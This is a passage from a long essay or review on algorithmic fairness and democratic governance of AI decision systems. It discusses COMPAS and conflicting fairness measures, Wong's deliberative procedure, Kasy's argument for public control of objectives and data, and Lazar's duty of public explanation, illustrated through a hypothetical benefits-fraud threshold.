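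She also calculated the effect of the imbalance under a simple sentencing policy that gives everyone with a higher score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and penalties a year apart, Black defendants in this category would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. The policy is hypothetical, but the example shows why a defendant might care little that the score means the same for everyone.

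### From conflicting measures to a public debate

Wong borrows the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's idea that each fairness measure reflects somebody's interests. A judge wants to know what share of the people with high scores will reoffend, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). A defendant who won't reoffend worries about the false positive rate. Wong adds the interests of people who live near the defendants. If a fairness constraint makes the score less accurate, courts may release more people who go on to commit violent crimes, and the victims can complain of unfairness too.

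Better engineering cannot settle which of these complaints matters most, because people disagree about what would count as better. A 2018 talk by Narayanan covered 21 definitions of fairness. Wong argues that anti-discrimination law does not fully settle what fairness requires, because a model can disadvantage groups that no law mentions and because laws change slowly. Officials could still fill these gaps in the law.

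His case also assumes that at least some of the competing choices are equally justifiable, and argument can rule out some choices. Chouldechova, for instance, sets aside the measure that would flag an equal share of each group, because it is hard to see why anyone should want this when predicting crime. But this kind of argument rules out neither of the two measures in the COMPAS dispute.

Step 4, the claim that those affected ought to have a say, is the weakest part of the argument. Wong mentions the principle that it is wrong to impose serious risks on people without their consent, but he doesn't rely on it, and he could hardly do so, because somebody would veto any measure. He relies more on the "all-affected principle" in democratic theory, which says that a decision should include the people it significantly affects, directly or indirectly. The word "indirectly" allows the view that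 elected government is enough, since claimants vote for the government that runs the benefits agency.

Wong has a better reason for wanting more than a vote. He thinks that exchanging reasons shows respect for people's views and teaches decision-makers about harms they would not have noticed. He therefore criticizes a project by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018), who asked members of the public to vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, and then designed the algorithm accordingly. Nobody had to give reasons or respond to anyone else's. The same criticism applies to a general election, in which few voters will hear an argument about needless checks.

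Even so, people who disagree about fairness may also disagree about settling it through public debate. Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues (2019), in *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy*, connect definitions of fairness with different ideas of democracy. In one of these, "competitive" democracy, people have passions and interests that discussion cannot reconcile, and what matters is that the losers can try again later. Someone who sees politics this way would prefer a well-run vote to a long deliberation. Wong admits that a full defence of his view would have to show why deliberative democracy is better than the alternatives.

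### Four conditions for a fair decision

Wong takes his procedure from "accountability for reasonableness", which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health services and insurers. These bodies cannot pay for every treatment, and their patients disagree about what should come first. General principles of justice don't settle how far to favour the sickest patients over treatments that would do more good in total. Daniels and Sabin therefore ask what kind of process would give a patient who loses out sufficient reason to accept the decision. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* (Badano, 2017) reports that the British National Health Service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all drawn on their answer. Wong sees the same structure in the choice of a fairness measure, where arithmetic forces a choice between reasonable claims,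 much as a limited budget does in medicine. The four conditions he adapts apply equally well to the benefits agency's threshold.

The publicity condition requires the agency to publish its decision and its reasons. If it sets the threshold at 0.2, it has to announce that it considers a missed wrong claim four times as bad as a needless check, and explain why. Wong adds that operators must describe the consequences in plain language, including which groups will gain and lose, and that a system is illegitimate if they don't. As well as the threshold, the agency would have to state that it expects to check 300 people in every 1,000, that 180 of them will have done nothing wrong, and who those people are likely to be.

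Under the relevance condition, the reasons must be ones that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant if they were seeking terms they could all justify to each other. The stress of a check, the debt that builds up while an overpayment goes unnoticed and the cost to public funds would all seem to qualify. It would not be relevant that the supplier's software came with a threshold of 0.5, or that a large number of checks looks tough before an election. Daniels suggests testing reasons by involving a broad range of the people affected, so the agency would need to hear from at least claimants and inspectors.

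Claimants must also be able to challenge the decision, and the agency must be willing to change it. This revision and appeals condition covers the threshold as well as the result of any one check. If checks that should take three weeks took three months, a needless check would do more harm than the agency had assumed, and the agency would need to reconsider the ratio of four to one.

Finally, the regulative condition requires public regulation to ensure that the other conditions are met. Wong is mainly concerned with private organisations, so at the benefits agency this condition would also cover the contractor that built the model.

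Amsterdam came fairly close to trying this with Smart Check, a model that selected applications for social assistance for further investigation. Its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, on Overheid.nl, disclosed that the model used 15 data points and reported on an analysis of its bias. Residents took part in its development, according to openresearch.amsterdam, and two parties on the city council asked for an extra session on how it worked and how it had performed. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city found bias in testing and revised the model, but that some biases, including against women, remained in a live pilot. The city then scrapped the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam, by contrast, said it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

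Testing the model and being ready to drop it clearly made a difference in Amsterdam, but it is harder to tell whether public debate did. An alderman decided to stop the project and the elected council agreed, which is roughly how Himmelreich would want such decisions to be made.

### Who counts as fair-minded

Daniels and Sabin never properly define the "fair-minded" people on whom the relevance condition depends. They compare them to footballers who accept the rules because they promote the game, but this is little help when people disagree about what the game is for. Suppose a claimants' group says the agency should never investigate anyone on the basis of a statistical prediction. If officials may call the group unreasonable, they can dismiss any objection they dislike; otherwise, almost any sincere reason will count as relevant. Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Legitimate allocation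 of public healthcare* (2009) that the condition does not, in general, enable institutions to tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones.

Badano objects that the condition admits too many considerations and gives decision-makers no rule for weighing them, so they fall back on intuition. Nobody can inspect an intuition, and it can conceal the influence of powerful interests. His example is Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. In Britain in 2005, newspapers and patient groups pressed local health authorities to pay for it in early-stage cancer before the European regulator had received the information it needed to assess the drug's safety for that use. One authority that had refused changed its decision after a meeting with the health secretary. An official who tells the public that a ratio of four to one simply seems right could be giving in to similar pressure, and publishing the ratio would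 not reveal it.

He also objects that the relevance condition lets decision-makers add up small benefits to many people until they outweigh a serious loss to a few. He suggests replacing it with a "full acceptability condition", under which decision-makers must try to find rationales "that each reasonable person can accept". He defines reasonable people as those committed to decisions that everyone with the same commitment can accept. Since somebody always loses, he follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in looking for the arrangement most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. Decision-makers find it by comparing people in pairs and asking who has the stronger complaint. Wong adopts this condition because it would stop an agency from citing overall efficiency to override the claims of the most vulnerable.

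The replacement would have large consequences for the benefits agency, because the formula for the threshold adds expected costs across people, which is the sort of reasoning Badano wants to restrict. If we compare individuals instead, a claimant who goes without income during a needless check has a far stronger complaint than a taxpayer who loses a fraction of a penny to someone else's overpayment. This comparison favours very few checks, or none. But if claimants must later repay their overpayments in one sum, the person with the strongest complaint may be someone whose error the agency missed. The condition focuses the question on particular people's losses, but participants still have to agree on how bad those losses are. Badano offers it only as a promising direction, and notes that some versions of this reasoning let the number of people affected matter in certain cases.

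He also doubts that ordinary members of the public would reason in this way, since they would have to put themselves in the position of everyone affected, even when they have much to lose. That is awkward for Wong, who wants a debate open to the public, because the debate becomes less open the more strictly the condition limits what people may say. Wong recognises a related danger, that insisting on rational argument and consensus could exclude people who express themselves differently. He suggests making room for personal stories and rhetoric, as the political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed.

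### A channel for dissent, or reasons that everyone could accept

Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argue in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their choice of fairness measure for the context and give those affected a channel "to actively assent or dissent". They also want people to ask whether it is fair to build the system at all, a question they think researchers have neglected. For example, researchers had tacitly accepted the prediction of mental health from social media posts, but users objected when Facebook classified teenagers as feeling "insecure" or "worthless". Skirpan and Gorelick expect more of these disputes where the learning objective is contentious. People disagree far more about the goal of a model that predicts reoffending, for instance, than about the goal of one that looks for tumours in scans.

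Their proposal requires less than Wong's. A channel for dissent could be a formal process for challenging results, or it could be ongoing work with a community to settle disputes. They do not say how much dissent would make a system unfair. If the people who were checked needlessly objected to the threshold and everyone else approved, the agency would have met the condition but would still not know what to do.

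*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone who may impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. But people will disagree about what is adequate. If a bank can judge by its own standards whether it has justified refusing a loan, accountability becomes a formality. If the applicant's standards always prevail, anyone with unusual beliefs can object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

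Binns's solution is public reason, which requires the bank to justify its system by moral principles and factual claims that all reasonable people could accept. A landlord's preference for tenants of one religion fails this test, even when a model has learned it from old rental records. Public reason also limits the complaints of decision subjects. A tenant who used to benefit from the landlord's preference has no good complaint when somebody removes it from the model.

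He also answers the claim that democratic laws already do this. He argues that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that having to account for a particular system forces its operator to state its goals and limits. That seems right about the benefits agency, whose threshold could easily have come from a supplier. He adds that people may be able to judge a system without knowing how it produces each output, because sometimes the goal it serves is what matters. The agency could explain why it treats a miss as four times as bad as a needless check even if nobody could explain any individual score.

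Public reason does not require a debate, however, because an official could work out a suitable justification alone. Public reason is also better at excluding bad reasons than at choosing between good ones. Everyone can accept that sparing people needless checks and protecting public money are both good reasons, but these reasons support different thresholds. Wong's procedure at least obliges the agency to hear from people who weigh them differently. Somebody must still decide or hold a vote afterwards, and Wong leaves those arrangements to later work.

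### Whether the debate is too narrow

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, cites Wong's claim that people should choose fairness measures democratically, and argues that democracy requires a wider debate. Green says the mathematical conflict between fairness measures creates a painful choice when a disadvantaged group has a higher rate of whatever the model predicts and the system harms the people it flags. A debate confined to fairness measures takes both conditions as given.

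Green supports this with the example of a perfect risk score, which would make no mistakes and so would satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute. Courts that relied on it would still jail Black defendants before trial more often than white defendants, because past and present discrimination has left more Black people in conditions that lead to crime. Green does not think biased arrest records explain all the difference. The example is persuasive because it separates the conflict between fairness measures from the injustice that made people care about that conflict.

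He proposes instead to change what happens before and after the decision. Governments can reduce the difference in risk through better access to education, welfare and housing. They can also make a high score less harmful by responding with support instead of detention. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention before trial for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending.

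The benefits agency could do something similar. Half the claims in group A might be wrong because its members fill in the forms in a second language. If clearer forms brought the base rate down to 20%, the same as in group B, the agency could satisfy all three measures at once. If it also kept paying people while it checked their claims, needless checks would do less damage, and the gap between 40% and 10% would matter less in the meantime.

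Green's objection is a fair criticism of Wong's paper, which explicitly sets aside the question of which uses of algorithms are permissible, but it is weaker against the procedure. The four conditions allow a claimant to say that the real problem is the forms, and Skirpan and Gorelick already want to discuss whether to build the system. The danger is that whoever sets the agenda can limit the debate. An agency that asks only about the threshold can treat everything else as off topic.

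Green's own approach still leaves people to disagree about whether a particular difference between groups results from oppression and about which reforms would reduce it. He accepts that these questions are politically contested. Reforms to schools and housing also take years to work, and the agency must decide whom to check in the meantime.

### When a fair debate supports an unfair rule

A debate as wide as Green wants could still produce an unfair rule. Suppose the agency publishes everything, hears from both groups and promises to review its decision. After long discussion, most participants decide that checks should be equally reliable in both groups, and they accept the resulting false positive rates of 40% and 10%. Although their reasons are relevant and they have listened to the people who will lose, the rule might still be unfair to people in group A with correct claims.

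Whether open public debate is part of fairness depends on how a procedure can make its result fair. John Rawls distinguished several possibilities. Any result of a fair lottery is fair, because there is no separate standard for who ought to win. In a criminal trial there is such a standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, and a trial that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

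Daniels claims that accountability for reasonableness makes decisions fair as well as legitimate. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, replies that Daniels is unclear about what sort of fairness this is, and that his framework is not a paradigm case of any classic kind. Rid suggests "constrained pure procedural justice", which most naturally means that a fair process settles what is fair, as in a lottery, but only among options that an independent standard has not already excluded.

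This suits the benefits agency fairly well. There may be no correct answer to whether the threshold should be 0.2 or 0.5, and then a fair process is the most anyone can ask for. But a rule that singled out a small religious minority for checks would be unfair however carefully people had discussed it. Excluding such a rule takes something besides debate, such as a constitutional right, anti-discrimination law or Badano's condition. These limits can also exclude choices that people make for good reasons. Green notes that American law would often forbid courts to set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, even to make error rates more equal.

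The fairness that open debate can supply is therefore procedural. A claimant who loses the argument will know the reasons for the threshold, will have had a chance to answer them and can ask the agency to reconsider. Those are good grounds for accepting that the agency made the decision properly, but they do not guarantee that the threshold or the fairness measure is fair. The 200 people in group A who face needless checks may be right to say that it isn't.

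## The view that the public must control objectives and the resources behind them

The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the public should choose the objectives of these systems and control the resources that now let others choose them. When people debate the thresholds and false positive rates of a benefits agency's model, for example, the agency has already decided what the model is for. It could instead have trained a model to find people who claim less than they are owed, and some claimants may care more about that choice than about any fairness measure.

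Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, starts from a textbook definition of AI as a system that takes in data and acts to maximize a measurable quantity. Somebody has to choose that quantity, and because people want different things, almost any choice makes some better off and others worse off. Kasy (2025), in *The Means of Prediction*, a book for general readers, adds that the choice falls to whoever controls the data, computing power, technical expertise and energy needed to build the system. He calls these resources the "means of prediction", after Marx's means of production.

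Kasy thinks critics of AI too often look for a malfunction. A social media feed that promotes outrage to sell advertising and hiring software that rejects people who probably have relatives to care for are both working as their owners intended. Kasy's less obvious example is an employment office that maximises the share of its proposed matches that end in a job. If it also penalises people for refusing a match, it can succeed by placing them in lower-paid work below their skill level.

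This correction is useful, though it can be hard to tell an error from a conflict of interest, as with the health-care model that predicted cost.

### Weighing one person's gain against another's loss

Kasy uses a standard tool of welfare economics to make such conflicts explicit. Let V_i measure how well off person i is, and let a social welfare function F(V_1, ..., V_n) turn everyone's welfare into a single number. If a system changes each person's welfare by a small amount dV_i, social welfare changes by

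dF = Σ ω_i dV_i

Σ sums over all n people. The welfare weight ω_i is the rate at which F rises as person i becomes better off (the partial derivative ∂F/∂V_i). If welfare is measured in euros, the ratio of two people's weights is how much an extra euro for one counts relative to an extra euro for the other.

Suppose a new model would change which claims the agency pays at once and which it holds back for checking. It would leave Anna, who has a part-time salary, €100 better off, and Ben, who has no other income, €60 worse off. With a weight of 1 on each,

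dF = (1 × 100) − (1 × 60) = +40

and the agency should adopt the model. If a euro for Ben counts three times as much as a euro for Anna,

dF = (1 × 100) − (3 × 60) = −80

and it should not. The verdict changes once Ben's euro counts for more than 100/60, or about 1.67, times as much as Anna's. More accurate prediction of the model's effects would not settle which weights are right.

Equal weights treat an extra euro for a billionaire as worth the same as an extra euro for someone who is starving, so they are less neutral than they may look. Kasy calls this very anti-egalitarian and notes that some work in law and economics does it anyway. The agency would also have to decide whose welfare counts and whether to measure it by people's own preferences or by resources such as income, health and rights. And the framework excludes some moral views from the start. A libertarian who thinks any result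 of voluntary exchange is just will not accept that Anna's and Ben's gains and losses decide whether a result is just.

The formula can also be used to infer weights from a decision. If the agency adopts the model, it acts as though Ben's euro counts at most 1.67 times as much as Anna's. Kasy suggests reading such implied weights as a measure of whose interests have power. But that inference assumes that officials knew the effects of their decisions. An agency that never asked how the model would affect Ben would show the same implied weights as one that knew and disregarded the effect.

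### What fairness measures leave unquestioned

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, criticise the leading notions of fairness on three grounds. These notions legitimise inequality that differences in "merit" seem to justify, they consider only how people fare within one system, and they ignore inequality inside each group. Kasy adds that "merit" usually means whatever serves the decision-maker's objective. When a firm hires, its objective might be

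E[h(X) × (Y − c)]

where Y is what an applicant would contribute to profits, c is the wage, and h(X) is 1 if the firm hires someone with recorded facts X and 0 if it does not.

If 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another would be profitable to hire, a model that predicted this perfectly would hire exactly those 80 people. Like Green's perfect risk score, it would satisfy every measure at issue in the COMPAS dispute, even if applicants in the second group were less profitable only because more of them had to leave at five to collect their children. Kasy traces this way of thinking to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination, which took the decisions of profit-maximising firms in competitive markets as the standard. On that view, preferring a man to a woman is bias only if hiring the woman would have made more money.

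The criticism doesn't apply to every measure. This model would fail a rule that the firm must hire an equal share of each group. Measures based on merit also detect a real wrong, since a firm that rejects profitable applicants out of prejudice will fail them. But Kasy is right that we learn little about the objective when a model passes them. A perfect model at the benefits agency would flag every wrong claim and no others, and it would still do nothing for people who had never claimed what they were owed.

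### Why the resources matter

In the policy brief *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) explains why a few firms came to control the largest models. He treats predictive accuracy as an output that developers produce from data and computing power, and cites a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022. One part of the prediction error shrinks in proportion to N^−0.34, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and another in proportion to D^−0.28, where D is the amount of training text. Halving the first part takes a model about 7.7 times as large, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much text. Firms that wanted the best models therefore spent billions on both, and universities and other non-commercial groups could not keep up.

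The benefits agency, by contrast, could train its model on an ordinary computer. It mainly needs records of past claims, which it already holds, and expertise, which it buys from a contractor. Kasy recognises that, outside language modelling, data are often scarcer than computing power. He gives particular attention to data about individuals because the most contested decisions depend on them.

One might expect privacy rights to give people control over these data. Kasy argues that they cannot, even when they work perfectly. His example of perfect protection is differential privacy, a guarantee that any published result, such as a trained model, would have been almost as likely without your record. Formally, a randomised procedure M provides it if

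P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible results and every pair of databases X and X′ that differ by one person's record. When ε is 0.1, adding your record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. A model trained in this way can still learn patterns that hold across many people, and those patterns are what decision systems use.

Suppose a health insurer pays 10,000 patients €20 each for their records under this guarantee. It learns to predict a disease from facts that are already public, and raises premiums by €500 for everyone at high risk. Each patient had reason to accept, because withholding one record would have changed almost nothing, but the high-risk patients end up €480 worse off. Economists call the effects of one person's data on other people data externalities. Like the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, Kasy concludes that the people who may suffer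 the consequences must decide together which data an organisation may collect.

This is a strong argument against relying on individual consent, but a weaker one for public control of data. A law forbidding insurers to set premiums by predicted illness would prevent the same harm and still let researchers use the records.

### Better objectives and self-determination

Kasy gives two reasons for wanting democratic control. The instrumental reason is that companies seek profit, so they will adopt a socially better objective only when it is profitable or when they are forced to. Teaching engineers ethics may change what they want, but it doesn't change what their jobs require. Outside pressure can come from strikes, boycotts, bad press, lawsuits, taxes and legislation, so Kasy looks to unions, journalists, judges and politicians as well as engineers. The intrinsic reason is that self-determination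 is a goal in itself, and people whose lives depend on one another can achieve it only by making some decisions together.

The intrinsic reason can apply when the instrumental one does not. If a company happened to choose the objective that the public would have chosen, only the intrinsic reason would remain. If a majority chose to direct needless checks at an unpopular minority, people would be governing themselves, but the result would be worse. The instrumental reason also needs some adjustment for a public agency, which makes no profit. Its officials can have narrow aims too, such as meeting a savings target, but voters already have some control over them.

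Wielinga and Buijsman defend the intrinsic side by appealing to relational equality, the idea that people should deal with one another as equals. Drawing on Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie's work on courts, they stress "voice", the opportunity to be heard, and "benevolence", a decision-maker's evident willingness to consider someone's needs. A judge who listens shows the people in court that they have standing in their community, which supports their self-respect. On this view, an agency that imposes a threshold without hearing any claimants treats them badly, even if the threshold is excellent. This moral argument does not depend on experiments about what people perceive as fair.

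Their other argument, which supports their claim that the Dutch systems dominate citizens, comes from Iris Marion Young. She holds that a just society enables people to develop and express their abilities, and to take part in determining their actions and the conditions of those actions. Institutions oppress people by preventing the first and dominate them by preventing the second. A kind and competent contractor would therefore still dominate claimants by setting a threshold they had no power over. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that Young leaves open how much influence over someone's life amounts to domination. Without some limit, the argument would also require new democratic procedures in electricity and accountancy.

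### Three meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies also talk about democratising AI, often meaning something quite different. Lin separates three senses of the phrase.

Democratising *use* gives more people access to AI. Google's system for detecting a diabetic eye disease, for example, has screened patients in India, where eye doctors are scarce. But wider use also spreads a system's faults, as it did when many American hospitals adopted the model that understated Black patients' needs.

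Democratising *development* brings more people into building systems. Meta, for example, lowered the technical barriers in 2022 by sharing a large language model with researchers. Lin doubts that wider participation in development changes much when everyone builds on the same models and data, since the same people may then lose out repeatedly. Participatory design involves users and other affected people in choices about a system, and might have caught the lack of menstrual cycle tracking in Apple's "comprehensive" health-tracking app. But a survey of industry laboratories that Lin cites found that such participation gave people no power to decide.

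Democratising *governance* gives people a share in deciding which systems organisations should build, for what purpose and under what limits. Kasy's argument relies on this sense of "democratising". A claimant who could download the agency's model and improve its code would still have no say over whom it flagged. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which the attractive label discourages people from asking whether any power has changed hands.

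### Lotteries, delegable votes and workplace councils

Kasy says that his book does not describe democratic institutions in detail. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality at the City University of New York, he proposed two legal steps. First, anyone who runs an automated decision system would have to disclose its objective. Then citizens' councils, with members chosen at random, would debate the objective and make "possibly binding" decisions to change it. His precedent is Ireland, where randomly selected citizens discussed marriage equality and abortion and recommended liberal reforms. Giving councils the power to bind an operator goes further than letting them make recommendations, and is the harder part of his proposal.

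Under the lottery described in the policy brief, a representative group of the people with a stake in a system would meet regularly, gather information and then decide. Kasy also suggests liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to anyone they trust, who may pass it on. This is easier for people who have no time for meetings, though a few popular delegates could end up with most of the votes.

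Neither method guarantees that small groups will be heard. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 100 people will include none of its members about 13% of the time (0.98^100). Wielinga and Buijsman, following Young, want organisers to make specific arrangements for oppressed groups and give their views due weight. That would mean reserving places for them, or at least drawing the lottery separately within groups.

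Kasy wants employees to have a say over which data their company collects and what its systems maximise. He argues that their wages are at stake. Suppose ten warehouse workers pack 1,000 parcels a day, and an eleventh would add 80. With a new system the ten pack 1,500, but an eleventh would add only 30. In a competitive labour market, pay follows what an additional worker contributes, so wages can fall while output rises. Since these decisions also affect people who work elsewhere, he would have some of them made for a whole industry.

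Kasy wants decisions to be made democratically at every level, from the workplace to the world. He told the Stone Center that he expects less partisan conflict over a system at a local school or police department than over national politics. That is plausible, but someone must still choose the level at which each decision is made. Claimants, taxpayers and caseworkers would probably disagree about how much weight to give a needless check, so choosing which of them sit on the benefits agency's council partly determines the weighting before the council meets.

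### Whether buyers already discipline firms

One objection to this view is that no further control is necessary, because a company that chooses a bad objective for its AI will lose business. Companies use data, computers, skilled staff and energy to make all kinds of goods, and nobody proposes that a citizens' council should decide what goes into products such as shampoo. Customers who dislike a product can stop buying it.

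This reply fails for most of the systems discussed so far, because the people they affect are not the customers. Courts bought COMPAS, and defendants had no choice of supplier. Job applicants can't choose which screening software an employer uses. Kasy argues that even when people do choose a service, companies deliberately make it hard to leave. You can call someone who uses another phone company, but social networks prevent their users from connecting across platforms, although there is no technical obstacle. This is a good criticism of the current market, but it is less clearly a case for democratic control of objectives, since a law requiring platforms to connect with one another might restore competition.

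In Stone Center's interview, he also compares AI companies' use of online text to the enclosure of England's common land, which turned shared fields into private property. If the companies built their models by appropriating other people's work, customers' later choices do not make the original taking fair. The analogy is limited because enclosure kept villagers off the land, whereas an article copied into a training set is still online, and its author loses mainly if the model replaces paid work. The analogy also has little relevance to a benefits agency that trains a model on its own files.

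Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that an absolute right for companies to do as they like with their property is especially hard to defend for AI, because many systems contain open-source components, benefit from publicly funded research and depend on the labour of people who don't own them. These facts weaken the owner's claim to sole control, but they don't establish who else should set the objective, or how much of it they should set.

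The argument may not be specific to AI. Drug companies and oil companies also pursue profit, and their choices also produce winners and losers. Kasy's appeal to self-determination is general, and he presents it as part of an unfinished project of extending democracy into the economy. Readers who reject that project will need a reason specific to AI. Data externalities provide one, though not for every system. A more practical reason is that a trained system has a stated learning objective, which a law can require its operator to disclose, whereas a factory's priorities may be spread across thousands of managers' decisions. This makes public control easier to attempt for AI than for most industries, even if the moral case is much the same.

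### Generative systems and the publics that would govern them

*From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026), a review of the book, accepts its account of power but makes two criticisms. One is that a complex model can rely on hidden proxies, so people may know its objective without knowing how it behaves. The other is that the book mainly concerns systems that predict an outcome within a defined decision. Generative systems, which produce text, images and video, can also change how citizens form their opinions. They can flood public debate with synthetic media and personalised misinformation, so people may be less able to govern AI by the time they try to.

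Kasy describes the training objective of language models as a mixture of predicting the next word and earning high ratings from human judges, and says that owners' values enter most explicitly through the ratings. His question about who picks the objective therefore applies to chatbots too, but this does not answer Tao's worry about voters. If a few companies shape what people read, a public vote on those companies' objectives may partly reflect the companies' influence.

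Tao concludes that societies must protect the conditions for democratic control as well as demand the control itself. The review presents manipulation as a risk but does not measure its extent. Among the proposed institutions, a panel that meets in person and questions witnesses has some protection from manipulation, while liquid democracy run through digital tools would be more exposed.

### Whether regulation would be enough

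Bachmann and colleagues agree with Kasy that collective control should extend beyond data to infrastructure, objectives and design choices. *Participatory AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that workers should own the tools that support their labour and communities should govern those that shape civic life, and that both should have a share of the value as well as a right to decide. But in its own agricultural case, private companies may need to own some data to recover the cost of the equipment that collects them, and the data might not exist otherwise.

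For public agencies, owning the resources is not enough, as the Dutch municipalities showed. Ownership also doesn't seem necessary, because a legislature could set how much a missed wrong claim counts relative to a needless check and require any contractor to use that ratio. Bogiatzis-Gibbons calls democratic control over the state's own use of AI "weak" control. Weak control requires openness about the systems, laws that voters can influence through fair elections, and supervision by a body independent of the executive. "Strong" control would also cover private systems, including whether to allow AI in a given part of life.

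Regulation can achieve much of this for private systems too. It can ban a use, forbid certain data or require a company to pay for the harm it causes. Kasy objects that minimal rules aimed at the worst harms are not enough, and he has a point, since a company can obey every prohibition and still design its feed to maximise advertising revenue. But regulation can go beyond minimal rules. Kasy himself counts legislation and taxes among the ways to change what companies pursue, so regulating an objective and controlling it differ largely in degree.

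A regulator needs some of the means of prediction. Showing that the health-care model understated Black patients' illness required access to its scores and the patients' records, and people who could analyse them. A public body with legal authority but no data or expertise would have to take the operator's word for what the system does. Regulators have less need to own computers or power stations, except where only a handful of companies can build a system that the public depends on. Such a company can threaten to withdraw the service if it dislikes the rules, and a government that cannot build or buy a replacement may have to give way.

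## The view that those in charge must publicly justify the whole system

Citizens may be able to control a decision system without owning it or choosing its objective. Most voters could not draft a national budget, but they can hear a finance minister defend one and then vote the government out. On a fourth view, officials may likewise choose a system's learning objective and threshold, provided that the public can judge those choices and punish the people who made them. Officials would have to do more than the law usually requires, and citizens less than they would under Kasy's councils.

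### Reasons that citizens can check

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a just society must treat people as equals and let them see that it does. People disagree about justice, make mistakes about it and misread one another's interests, so someone claiming benefits has good reason not to take the agency's word that it treats them as an equal. Christiano also holds that agencies and courts get their authority mainly from serving the aims of an elected assembly. Political theorists have concluded from his work that an official decision is legitimate only if it serves the lawmaker's ends, rests on reasons that match those ends, and makes those reasons available to the people it affects.

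Machine learning may help an agency serve the legislature's goals, because an accurate model finds more of the wrong claims the legislature wanted the agency to find. But machine learning threatens the other two conditions.

Police may fine a driver whose measured speed was above the limit, but they may not fine someone for owning a sports car, even if sports car owners speed more often. Decisions based on a model's scores rest on this second, statistical kind of reason, because the model scores a claim by its resemblance to past claims.

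This seems right about fines, but the benefits agency uses its scores only to decide which claims to check, and an inspector then looks at the facts. Police also choose which roads to watch based on where people tend to speed. Statistical reasons are much easier to defend for deciding where to look than for deciding what somebody is owed. The distinction no longer holds if the agency stops a claimant's payments during a check, or if busy inspectors trust the score without looking at the facts.

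The reasons are also hard to make public. Many models store what they have learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, and researchers often can't explain why one design works better than another. Officials and journalists tend to overestimate the technology, which can fail in ways people would not expect. For example, changing a few pixels too slightly for anyone to notice can make a model misidentify a picture. Suppliers may also keep their models secret, and even if they published the weights, claimants would not be able to understand them.

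People cannot always explain their judgements either. A police officer who recognises a suspect cannot say how, and nobody asks for an explanation when an officer matches a driver to the photograph on a licence. A machine could take over that check without depriving anyone of an explanation. Where a model replaces a decision that officials used to explain, the agency using it must supply the missing reasons. It must explain publicly why it introduced the model, and must not let another model decide appeals.

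### A duty to explain, owed to the whole public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a general argument for such a duty. He thinks that power over other people always threatens their freedom, their equality with the powerful and their ability to govern themselves together, even when the powerful use it well. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. When they govern on high-stakes matters, this right comes from democratic authorisation.

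Lazar adds a "publicity requirement": a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power meet these standards. Authorising someone is like consenting, and people who don't know what they are agreeing to have hardly consented. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents by computer to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Since she can't show that the town appointed her, you have no more reason to obey her than to obey any other passer-by.

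Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, whose authority they use, while most writers think they owe them mainly to the person affected by a decision. On this view, if the agency needlessly checks a claim using a threshold that nobody had the right to set, it wrongs every citizen, including those who never claim benefits. So the agency need not explain every check as it happens, but it must be able to explain the system if citizens ask.

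According to Lazar, citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what data developers trained it on, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a slightly different model would have reached a different result, and which people were responsible. He does not ask for a detailed technical account of the model. He cites the Australian "Robodebt" scheme, which sent thousands of debt notices to people whom an automated system judged to have been overpaid benefits. An explanation of its decisions revealed that it averaged people's income, which Lazar says it should not have done. Averaging can make someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appear to have been earning while claiming, an error people can recognise without understanding machine learning.

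Proper authority also requires an audit trail. At the benefits agency, the trail would run from a check to the threshold of 0.2, then to the official who approved the threshold, the minister who gave that official the power, and the legislature. If it stopped at the contractor, nobody with the right to choose the threshold would have chosen it. Lazar's own example is online copyright, where governments leave enforcement to digital platforms, which avoid liability by promptly blocking pirated material. The platforms therefore block too much, and in effect rewrite the law without authorisation.

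Lazar asks for more than justification, because showing that a decision was good would not supply the missing authority. Citizens also need explanations of bad decisions, which nobody can justify.

Some critics say accuracy matters more, since a patient would rather have a drug that works than one whose effects doctors can explain. Lazar replies that in medicine, unlike in many other fields, trials can test the treatment, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both sides want the patient to recover. A court that jails a defendant before trial never learns what that person would have done if released. The benefits agency is somewhere in between. It can check a random sample of claims to see how accurate its model is, but it may want to save money while the claimant wants to be paid.

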